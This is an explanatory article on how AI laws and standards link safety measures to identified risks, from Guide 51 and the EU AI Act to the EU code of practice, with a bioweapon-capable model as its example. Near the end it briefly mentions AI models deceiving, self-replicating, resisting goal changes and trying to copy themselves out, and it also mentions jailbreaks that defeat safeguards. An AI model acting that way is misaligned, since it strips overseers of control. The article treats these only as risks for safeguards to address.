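# Must AI safety measures address specifically identified risks? Targeted mitigation and general risk reduction

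## What does it mean for a safety measure to address an identified risk?

Product safety rules commonly have a manufacturer first identify the harms its product could cause, then choose safety measures that address them. Laws, codes of practice and technical standards for artificial intelligence often set the same order for AI developers. The alternative is to reduce risk generally, with measures that are useful even if nobody knows in advance what could go wrong. The choice matters most for general-purpose AI models. These can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build them into many products, so nobody can list all their uses, let alone all their misuses.

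The terms "harm", "hazard" and "risk" come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, sets out how committees that draft international standards should deal with safety. It is still in use, and IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it for settings where people and machines reduce risk together. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A vial of a dangerous pathogen is a hazard wherever it is, but the risk also depends on who can get near it, how likely someone is to drop it, and whether anyone can limit the damage afterwards.

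A second standard, ISO 31000, covers every kind of risk an organisation faces and defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. This difference affects what counts as addressing a risk. In the ISO vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces, a company can "treat" a risk by transferring it to an insurer or by accepting it, though neither makes an attack less likely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its overall structure from ISO 31000 but its idea of safety from Guide 51, so it leaves out transfer and acceptance. It counts only what makes harm less likely or less severe, which is also what "measure" or "mitigation" usually means in AI safety.

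Residual risk is the risk that remains once the measures are in place. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that it can contain unidentified risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51 uses the word "safe" only for protection from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. A product can therefore meet the definition while having a hazard that nobody has recognised.

### The example: a model that might help make a biological weapon

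A general-purpose model that has learned a lot of biology helps students and drug researchers, but it might also help someone make a biological weapon. The hazard is the model's ability to explain how to make one. The risk is the probability of an attack that depends on the model's help, combined with the number of people the attack would hurt. It becomes an identified risk when a developer names and describes it in an assessment before choosing safety measures.

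A risk scenario is the chain of events that leads from the hazard to the harm. Here, a person with bad intentions and modest training gains access to the model, obtains guidance they could not have pieced together alone, acquires materials, produces the agent and releases it. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want developers to break such chains into discrete, measurable steps. This approach borrows from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers work forwards from a first event to its consequences (an event tree) and backwards from a failure to its possible causes (a fault tree).

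A safety measure works by breaking the chain of events in a risk scenario at some step, so a scenario with the wrong steps leads to the wrong measure. Campos and colleagues give an example from biology. A model that can read very long inputs can become dangerous through material it takes in during use, as well as through what it learned in training. A developer whose scenario starts from the training data would miss the person who supplies the model with papers.

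### The risk management cycle

Ziosi and colleagues describe five stages that most risk management standards share, under varying names.

1. *Planning* settles what the system is for, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable. For the biology model, the developer would have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.
2. *Identification* finds the hazards, the events that they could lead to and the consequences. The developer usually records the results in a risk register.
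3. *Analysis* estimates how probable and how severe each harm is. AI developers lean heavily on capability tests at this stage, for example on how well the model answers hard questions about pathogens.
4. *Evaluation* compares the estimate with the limit from the planning stage.
5. *Mitigation* reduces the risk if it is over the limit. The developer then assesses the risk again, and repeats the round until the risk is acceptable or the release is off.

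ISO/IEC Guide 51 applies its process of risk assessment and reduction to each hazard, so every resulting measure addresses an identified hazard. AI safety measures are less closely tied to specific hazards. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers mostly set their limits as capability thresholds, meaning levels of model ability that call for stronger measures, rather than as a probability and severity of harm. Without a concrete harm scenario, measures are harder to justify and calibrate.

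*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) works through a short case similar to the biology example. The hazard is a model's capability with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It comes from the training data, and there is too much data to remove the hazard completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers, so that it learns to decline harmful requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Training on human ratings can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, and whoever owns the risk has to accept that side effect or address it.

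### Three meanings of "targeted"

In that case, the developer trained the model on human ratings because of concerns about weapons, but the same training affects how the model responds to insults, medical worries and requests for malware. Whether the measure is "targeted" depends on whether the word means that someone chose it because of a named risk, that it acts only on that risk, or that someone tests it against that risk. A measure can meet some of these criteria and not others.

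A developer can adopt a safety measure because of one identified risk even though the measure also reduces others, as with the protection of a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters. In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced stricter protections with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* divides them into deployment measures, which target specific categories of misuse, above all the most dangerous weapons, and security controls, which aim to prevent theft of the weights. The full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), presents both as ways to prevent misuse. A developer can thus secure the weights with one named risk in mind, such as a biological attack, but the same controls also protect against thieves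 who want the model for fraud or hacking. A security team would test the controls in the same way, by trying to break in, whatever risk had led the company to install them.

A measure's reach also depends on how the assessor words the risk. If the register has an entry for "theft of the weights", the lock acts on exactly one risk. If the entries are "biological attack", "cyberattack" and "fraud", the same lock acts on three. Feakins and colleagues run into a similar difficulty with a model whose goals its developers have specified badly. It is unclear whether that counts as a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage or earlier, and who decides. Guide 51 calls for identifying each hazard but does not specify how finely to divide them. If a rule demanded measures with a narrow reach, a developer could easily satisfy it on paper by rewording the register.

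The developer's reason for choosing a measure is a firmer basis for classifying it. A developer chooses a targeted measure in order to reduce an identified risk, even if the measure also has other effects. A broad measure is meant to reduce many risks at once, including risks that nobody has identified. A measure can be both, as the lock on the weights is if the developer has both aims. A baseline measure is one that a rule requires of everyone the rule covers, whatever their own assessments find.

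ISO/IEC Guide 51 sets a demanding test of whether a measure addresses a risk. A standard that requires a measure to reach a certain performance should list the risks to be controlled, state the performance required of each measure and describe how to verify it. The guide's example is a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h that must stop within a given distance. Campos and colleagues apply the idea to AI by pairing an indicator of the risk, such as the model's score on a set of tasks, with an indicator of how well the measure works, such as how often a safeguard succeeds. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the other indicator must meet a threshold of its own.

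The analogy with brakes is imperfect. A vehicle's stopping distance is closely tied to whether it collides with something, but the share of dangerous questions a filter blocks is several steps removed from preventing an attack, and the scenario must include those steps.

### Four measures for the biology model

Suppose the developer of the biology model is considering four measures.

| Measure | Chosen because of the biological weapon risk? | Acts only on that risk? | Testable against that risk? |
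|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for dangerous biology requests | Yes | Nearly | Yes: send such requests and count what gets through |
| Refusal of all biology questions | Yes | No: also on other risks from biological advice | Yes, with the same requests |
| Access for vetted users only | Possibly | No: on most misuse by strangers | In part: testers can check the vetting |
| Delayed release | Possibly | No: on every risk of public use, while it lasts | Hardly |

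The filter comes closest to being targeted in all three senses. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic described using classifiers, models trained to recognise certain content, to monitor exchanges in real time and block uses of concern. Anthropic was most concerned about a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a forbidden field, which gives testers a specific failure to look for. A filter can also redirect requests instead of blocking them, and a single mechanism can address several named risks. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes certain requests about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

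Refusing all biology questions has the same rationale as the filter and would probably do better on the same test. People would still hesitate to call it targeted, usually because most of what it blocks is homework, medicine and ordinary research, rather than because of the range of risks it covers. Blocking homework reduces no risk, so a measure can block a wide range of uses while reducing a fairly narrow range of risks. It can also cause harm, for example by leaving a hospital laboratory without an answer about an infection. ISO/IEC Guide 51 warns against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one.

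Vetting screens people instead of requests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for cybersecurity and biology research that only vetted organisations can use. If the developer of the biology model did the same out of fear of a biological attack, vetting would keep out fraudsters as well. Testers could find out whether an impostor gets through the checks, but they would learn little about what an approved user with bad intentions could do. Vetting can also exempt people from another measure. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1, which is generally available, and Mythos 5.1, which is for trusted access, are the same model with different safeguards. In that arrangement, the safeguards on the public version provide the protection, and vetting reduces the burden they place on legitimate researchers.

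Of the four measures, delay guards against the widest range of harms. The ISO vocabulary recognises it in principle, since it lists deciding not to start an activity as a way to treat a risk. Something close to a delay happened in 2026. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had strictly limited distribution from early April, and a version for general use followed in June. A developer might delay the biology model until its filter is ready, which addresses a named risk, or it might want more time to see what the model can do, without naming any risk. The public cannot misuse a model it cannot reach, so either delay prevents the same harms while it lasts, including those nobody has thought of. Neither reduces the risks of use inside the company, which Ziosi and colleagues consider significant and under-scrutinised, because developers often use their most advanced systems internally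 first.

### The order of preference in Guide 51

ISO/IEC Guide 51 also ranks measures. Inherently safe design comes first, which means changing the product to remove the hazard or reduce the risk. Guards and protective devices come second, for what design cannot reasonably achieve. Information for users comes last and may not replace the other two. The guide uses this order because protections built into the product are likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions.

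Ziosi and colleagues arrange AI measures in a similar order, starting with the training data, then the model, the system around it, and the wider ecosystem, where developers share documentation and report incidents. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data comes closest to inherently safe design. The filter for biology requests is a guard. A blanket refusal is also a guard if a filter enforces it, but it moves up a level if the developer trains it into the model. Vetting resembles a guard too, while a usage policy that forbids weapons work is information for users. Delay fits none of the three steps, because they apply to a product that someone is going to use.

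The ranking is less certain to hold for AI. Ziosi and colleagues call filtering training data deceptively difficult. Early evidence suggests that filtering can make a model robustly ignorant of complex scientific subjects, but not rid it of simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Methods that remove a capability after training have a worse record, since determined users can often bring it back. A user who pastes long documents into the biology model may also restore some of what the developer left out.

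Even where the ranking holds, it has no bearing on how narrowly a measure acts. An emergency stop button, one of the guide's complementary protective measures, halts a machine whatever has gone wrong, while a guard over a single blade protects only against that blade. Both rank below safe design. A developer who followed the ranking would first try to build a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. The developer could do this by removing either a small set of papers on pathogens or all of microbiology from the training data, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

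## What do AI laws and standards require?

The European Union's AI Act turns much of the Guide 51 process into law. It defines risk in the same way, and its Article 9 requires companies to identify risks and adopt measures that address them, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or safety components of such products. Others are used for purposes listed in the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and policing.

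The biology model from the previous section is a general-purpose model, so it falls into neither group. The Act covers such models in a separate chapter, and a code of practice fills in the details. Article 9 would apply only if a company built the model into a high-risk system. A tool that ranks job applications is a simpler example of a high-risk system, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

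The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. The provider must manage risk continuously over the system's whole life, in four steps:

- (a) Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. The recruitment tool might rank women below equally qualified men.
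- (b) Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. An employer might use a tool built for hiring to decide whom to dismiss.
- (c) Evaluate other risks that come to light in data gathered after release. Complaints might reveal that the tool marks down people who took time off for illness.
- (d) Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures "designed to address the risks identified" in step (a).

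### Misuse and risks found after release

Step (d) refers only to step (a), which covers only intended use. Read literally, Article 9 would require the provider to estimate the risk that employers misuse the tool for dismissals and the risk that the complaints revealed, but not to adopt a targeted measure against either.

The requirements eventually cover a risk found after release if it arises in intended use, because the provider must repeat the four steps. Once the complaints have come in, the unfair treatment of people who were ill is a known risk, so the provider has to include it in the next round of identification and then address it. Misuse does not become covered in this way, because the dismissals remain outside the intended purpose however well known they become.

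Other provisions cover much of what is missing. Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under all four steps through design, as far as technically feasible. Recital 65, part of the Act's preamble, describes a process in which the provider mitigates foreseeable risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse. It does not require providers to train the system further to deal with misuse, but encourages them to consider doing so. Courts use recitals to interpret EU legislation, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe foreseeable misuse that could lead to a risk, and Article 14 includes such risks among those that human oversight should address.

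The provider of the recruitment tool therefore cannot ignore the dismissals. It could warn employers that the scores are not valid for existing staff, or make the tool reject staff records. The text is less clear about whether the measure has to be "targeted" in the sense of step (d), or whether a general warning against unintended uses would be enough.

Neither Article 9 nor the recital covers a risk that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, so the article doesn't require the provider to target such a risk until someone discovers it.

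### Which risks count, and how much may remain

Article 9(3) further limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. For example, Article 9 probably doesn't cover the risk that automated screening will put recruiters out of work, because the provider can do little about that by redesigning the tool.

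Taken literally, this limit would exclude from the process a grave risk that no redesign could reduce, and the provider would never have to judge whether that risk was acceptable. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), argues instead that nobody should deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures leave too much risk. The wording allows this view because a provider can nearly always supply some useful information about a risk, which is enough to bring the risk back within Article 9.

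The provider must also consider how the Act's requirements affect one another. For example, finding out whether the recruitment tool discriminates by ethnicity may require data on applicants' ethnicity, and collecting that data creates a privacy risk. A separate provision, Article 4a, now addresses this conflict. It lets providers process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A provider that addressed each risk in its register separately could easily miss such a conflict.

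Once the measures are in place, the residual risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall residual risk of the system. The overall requirement matters because individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose a system has ten independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a given year, and that 1% is acceptable for any single hazard. The chance that at least one of them causes serious harm that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, which may well be too high.

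The overall test can also favour broad measures. In the same example, a targeted measure that removed one hazard would reduce the total to about 8.6%, while a broad measure that cut the probability of every hazard by a fifth would reduce it to 7.7%. But if one hazard were over its own limit, the broad measure might not bring it below that limit, and the provider would still need a targeted measure for that hazard.

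Article 9(5) also follows Guide 51's order of preference. The last step is information, to which the article adds training, where appropriate, for deployers (the organisations that use the system). The provider must consider how much deployers can be expected to know when choosing measures.

### The testing duty

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, providers must test it to find "the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures". The tests must also show that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. Providers must set their metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. For the recruitment tool, the provider might limit how far the share of women among the top-ranked applicants can differ from their share among equally qualified applicants, and then test the tool on past applications. Setting the measure and the limit first makes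 it harder to choose whichever measure of fairness gives a flattering result.

This is weaker than the test in Guide 51, because Article 9 does not explicitly require providers to test each measure separately against the risk it addresses. A provider could test the finished tool and find that it met the threshold without learning whether the result came from better training data, a correction to the scores or the particular applications in the test. The metrics and thresholds must also suit the intended purpose, so misuse gets less attention here too.

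### When the duties apply

None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026.

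According to the recitals, the dates were postponed because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on European AI standards is still under way. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards, so companies should not count on another postponement if the standards are late again.

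Systems already on the market get more lenient treatment. If a provider sells the first unit of a recruitment tool before December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Tools for public authorities must eventually comply even if the design stays the same. The exemption could discourage some improvements, because a provider that redesigns an old tool to remove a newly discovered risk may then have to meet all the new requirements.

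The Omnibus did not amend Article 9, which disappointed critics who consider the requirements too heavy. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The duties could still shrink for AI in regulated products. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where providers can skip parts of the requirements because product legislation already gives equal or better protection.

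### Baseline measures for every high-risk system

Article 9 is one of eight articles in the part of the Act headed *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*. Most of the others impose baseline measures:

- *Data governance.* Data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must examine it for bias.
- *Logging.* The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
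- *Human oversight.* The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.
- *Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.* The system must perform consistently, cope with errors and faults, and resist attempts to manipulate it.

The provider also has to write technical documentation and instructions for use. The recruitment tool would need logs even if the assessment turned up no risk that logging would reduce.

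How much the provider must do still depends partly on the risk. Oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the logs must suit the system's purpose. Only a few requirements are specific enough to work as a checklist. One is that two competent people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt the police and border authorities. Every high-risk system therefore needs each baseline measure, but the form it takes will differ between a recruitment tool and a medical device.

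These measures also respond to identified risks. The recitals to the Digital Omnibus describe the requirements as addressing risks inherent to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. Legislators identified these risks for all providers and prescribed measures for them. Article 9 then requires each provider to identify and address the risks of its own system.

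Several of the baseline measures also help with risks that neither the legislators nor the provider identified. Overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and can then stop the system. Logs help people notice a problem and trace its cause, although they do not prevent harm on their own. The provider can then assess the new risk under Article 9 and adopt measures that target it.

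### How other texts connect risks to measures

Outside the EU, the best-known general text is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Its section on managing risk calls for a response to each of "the AI risks deemed high priority", so lesser risks may get no response. Responses can include mitigating, transferring or accepting a risk. NIST also recommends that organisations have procedures for responding to previously unknown risks once they identify them.

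ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, ties individual measures most closely to the risk assessment. An organisation decides how to treat its risks and then determines "all controls that are necessary" to do so. It compares these controls with a list in an annex to make sure it has not left out any it needs, and records which controls it has included or excluded and why. Checking the annex can lead an organisation to consider a measure that it would not have identified from its own assessment. The standard is voluntary, but companies can seek certification, and a customer can make certification a condition of a contract.

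Texts about the most capable models mostly tie safety measures to risk thresholds. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggested that developers commit in advance to specific mitigations at each threshold, then reassess the remaining risk in case those mitigations prove insufficient. In the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to explain how they would choose and implement mitigations "to keep risks within defined thresholds". They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments do not require a company to show which mitigation reduces which risk, as long as total risk stays within the limit.

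California made part of this approach binding. SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations "to address the potential for catastrophic risks", based on its assessments of whether a model has dangerous capabilities. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights, regardless of what the assessments find. The law lets developers choose their mitigations, but a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty.

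The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, takes its approach from guidance on responsible business. *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) advises companies to rank the harms they might cause by severity and likelihood, and to deal with the most significant before lesser ones. A company should draw up plans to "prevent and mitigate" harms it might cause or contribute to, with effort proportionate to its size, its involvement and the severity of the harm. The guidance is based on OECD principles that are themselves voluntary.

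The same guidance includes at least one measure that needs no identified risk. A developer that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned size could consider training a smaller or weaker one first. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from a civil society network, finds the guidance useful but criticises it for failing to identify the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment. This omission matters more when companies draw up their own lists of harms, as they do under this scheme.

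| Text | Operative phrase | Binding? | Level of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | "appropriate and targeted" | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures to identified risks; residual risk per hazard and overall |
| NIST framework | "the AI risks deemed high priority" | No | Per high-priority risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "all controls that are necessary" | No, unless a contract or law requires it | Per measure, through a written justification |
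| Seoul commitments | "to keep risks within defined thresholds" | No | Per threshold |
| OECD guidance | "prevent and mitigate" | No | Per harm, the most significant first |
| SB 53 | "to address the potential for catastrophic risks" | Yes, for the largest developers | Per capability assessment, as the developer's framework sets out |

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to tailor their measures to the specific risks they have identified, which is more than most of these texts require.

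### How lawyers read "targeted" and "acceptable"

The Act does not define "targeted". The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, called only for "suitable" measures. In the final text, the phrase "designed to address the risks identified" suggests that whether a measure is targeted depends on the provider's purpose, the first of the three meanings in the previous section. Article 9 does not prohibit measures that also reduce other risks. The testing duty is weak evidence against this reading, because a search for the "most" targeted measure implies that some measures are more targeted than others. A regulator could use that duty to argue that the recruitment tool's provider should correct the scoring that disadvantages women instead of withdrawing the ranking function for everyone. But the provider must also reduce each risk to an acceptable level, so it could not choose a narrower measure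 that left too much risk.

Legal scholars have concentrated on how much risk is acceptable. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, which could mean accepting almost any burden for a small gain in safety. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024) argued for a standard of reasonableness instead. The final text dropped the phrase but did not replace it with a clear standard.

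Teichmann proposes to fill the gap with "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle from British workplace safety law. ALARP divides risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are intolerable whatever the benefits, and those in the bottom band are so small that they need little attention. Risks in the middle band are tolerable only if the company has reduced them until the burden of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Teichmann places the AI practices that the Act bans in the top band and high-risk systems in the middle. The UK government had already mentioned ALARP in 2023 as a possible test for frontier models.

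The choice of standard can determine whether a provider has to adopt a measure. Suppose a further check on the recruitment tool would cost €300,000 and prevent an expected €200,000 of harm. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require the check, but ALARP probably would, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. Under the 2021 draft, the provider would have had to add the check if it was possible at all.

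Schneeberger, Hötzendörfer and Tschohl (2025) think the final wording opens the way to cost-benefit analysis. Another dispute is whether a system's usefulness can justify more residual risk. EU medical device law explicitly weighs risks against benefits to patients, so a device that detects cancer can carry more residual risk than one of little medical value. Ebers (2025) argues that the AI Act does not allow this trade-off, since it gives little weight to the benefits of the systems it regulates.

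The text gives some support to ALARP. It limits the duty to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate and calls for an "appropriate balance" in implementing measures. But providers must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding an explicit reasonableness test to the rule on residual risk, but the final text does not include it. ALARP is a plausible reading that a court could still reject. No court will apply the rule to a provider until the duties take effect.

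Even if courts adopted ALARP, providers would have to decide at what level a risk becomes intolerable. This is hardest for harms to fundamental rights, for which, as Teichmann notes, the Act sets no numerical thresholds. An engineer can estimate how often a machine will injure someone, but it is much harder to decide how much discrimination in hiring is acceptable or how much money preventing it would justify. The standards now in preparation will have to cover very different systems, so they are unlikely to settle such questions for each one.

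Cost-benefit analysis and ALARP are also biased against broad measures. Both compare a measure's cost with the risk it would remove, which a provider can estimate only for risks it has identified. If a measure mainly protects against risks that nobody has thought of, the comparison includes its full cost but leaves out most of its benefit.

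## What does the EU code of practice for general-purpose models ask for?

The biology model falls outside Article 9, but if it is among the most capable models, its provider has duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 does not use the word "targeted". On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published the voluntary code of practice on these duties.

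Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code's Safety and Security Chapter, which covers systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments and divide each into measures.

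*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Signatories can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, although doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers that have not signed must demonstrate compliance by other means and report their measures to the Commission's AI Office, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

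### Targeted methods and precaution

In recital (f) of the chapter, the signatories recognise that progress in AI safety includes "targeted methods that specifically address risks while maintaining beneficial capabilities". The recital's example is reducing biosecurity risks without unduly reducing a model's value for medicine. The signatories also acknowledge that such methods take more technical effort and innovation than less targeted ones.

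"Targeted" here mostly concerns side effects. The filter for dangerous biology requests and the refusal of all biology questions could both count as targeted under Article 9, but the filter fits recital (f) better because it blocks fewer harmless requests.

Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that incomplete scientific evidence is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. The signatories consider the principle particularly important for systemic risks that no one can yet fully assess from the available data.

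To build a narrow filter, a developer has to know which answers would bring an attacker closer to a weapon. If tests can't settle that, the two recitals support different responses. Recital (f) is a reason to keep studying the problem and block as little as possible. Recital (g) is a reason to restrict far more, or postpone the release, until the developer knows. Blocking little leaves people exposed if the danger is real, while heavy restriction or delay takes a useful tool away from researchers if it isn't.

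A developer can partly reconcile the two by starting with a wide restriction and narrowing it later. It could open the biology model to vetted laboratories first and extend access as it learns how people use the model. The chapter lists this approach among its examples of safety mitigations. But someone has to pay for the research that would justify narrowing the restriction, and a developer that has already met its obligations may have little reason to fund it unless it is losing customers.

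Recital (g) also has less practical effect than its name suggests. The signatories conclude from it only that developers should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. This means that a risk is identified earlier and on thinner evidence, and then goes through the ordinary process. The recital doesn't help with a risk that nobody has thought of. Both provisions are recitals, so they add no duties of their own.

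### From a named risk to a decision

A signatory must complete the full process before putting a model on the market, and must repeat it if later events undermine the conclusions. The duties apply to different things at different steps.

| Step | Duty | What the duty attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (2.1) | List the systemic risks | Four fixed risks, plus any that the developer finds |
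| Scenarios (2.2) | Describe how harm could come about | Each identified risk |
| Analysis (3.1 to 3.5) | Test the model, then model and estimate the risk | Each identified risk |
| Acceptance (4.1) | Set tiers and judge acceptability | Each identified risk, and the overall risk |
| Safety mitigations (5.1) | Implement "appropriate" mitigations | The model's systemic risks as a group |
| Security mitigations (6.1 and 6.2) | Meet a security goal | Expected attackers and a list of controls |
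| Report (7.3) | Document risks and measures | Risks and measures, described separately |

Every signatory must treat four risks as already identified, whatever its model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer of the biology model therefore does not have to discover the weapons risk itself. It must then search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using evidence that includes incidents and near misses with similar models.

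Some of the four entries are very broad. "Loss of control" includes misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Almost anything that makes a model easier to monitor or correct would address this identified risk, so a developer can adopt a broad measure and still name the risk it targets.

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk but leaves their number and detail to the developer. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people who misuse it in the scenario, so the developer's choice of scenario affects how demanding the tests must be. If the biology scenario features a student with a chatbot, the tests can be much less demanding than if it features a trained virologist with specialised software. Less demanding tests may show a smaller risk, which may lead the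 developer to choose weaker safeguards.

The analysis ends with an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. A signatory may give the estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

For each risk, Measure 4.1 then requires the developer to set at least one measurable tier that the model has not yet reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and can also include other factors, such as the model's tendencies. For the biology model, one tier might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a higher tier might be the ability to help an expert make a more dangerous one. The developer can use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, unless it is one of the four fixed risks.

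The safety framework must also describe the mitigations the developer would need once a model reaches each tier. Since each tier belongs to one risk, this is the chapter's most direct link between a measure and a named risk. The link is loose because the framework needs only a "high-level description", so an entry such as "stronger filters and access controls" might be enough.

The developer must judge whether each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The chapter gives no method for adding up risks as different as manipulation and biological attack. It does require a safety margin to allow for growing capabilities, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Uncertainty therefore makes the limit stricter, and the developer can meet it with either targeted or broad measures.

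If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, implement mitigations and repeat the process before proceeding.

### Safety mitigations that need not name a risk

Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations that are sufficiently robust against attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks or further training that removes a model's refusals. It does not mention individual risks. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, without requiring the developer to say which risk.

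The measure's eight examples include three of the four options that the developer of the biology model was considering: filtering requests, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The fourth, delay, comes under Measure 4.2 as a decision not to put the model on the market. Others among the eight examples are less closely tied to any particular harm, such as making a model's reasoning easier to inspect or providing communication protocols for AI agents.

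The chapter controls the outcome for each risk more tightly than the choice of measures. A signatory could rely on one broad measure for several risks, provided it can show that each of them ends up acceptable. One could argue that a requirement to name a risk is implicit, because the mitigations are meant to make systemic risks acceptable and a measure that reduces none of them can't be "necessary" for that. But this argument only excludes measures that reduce no systemic risk.

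The rules on testing restore part of the link between safety measures and specific risks. The more a signatory relies on a mitigation to judge a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that mitigation. If the developer of the biology model argues that the weapons risk is acceptable because of its filter, it has to test the filter thoroughly, including against people trying to get round it. If it also limits the number of requests per user but doesn't rely on that limit in its argument, light testing may be enough. A developer can therefore add a broad measure as a precaution without proving how well it works against each risk.

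### Security measures and expected attackers

For security, signatories set a goal that specifies which attackers, rather than which harms, their defences are meant to stop. The attackers must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. The glossary describes a non-state group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

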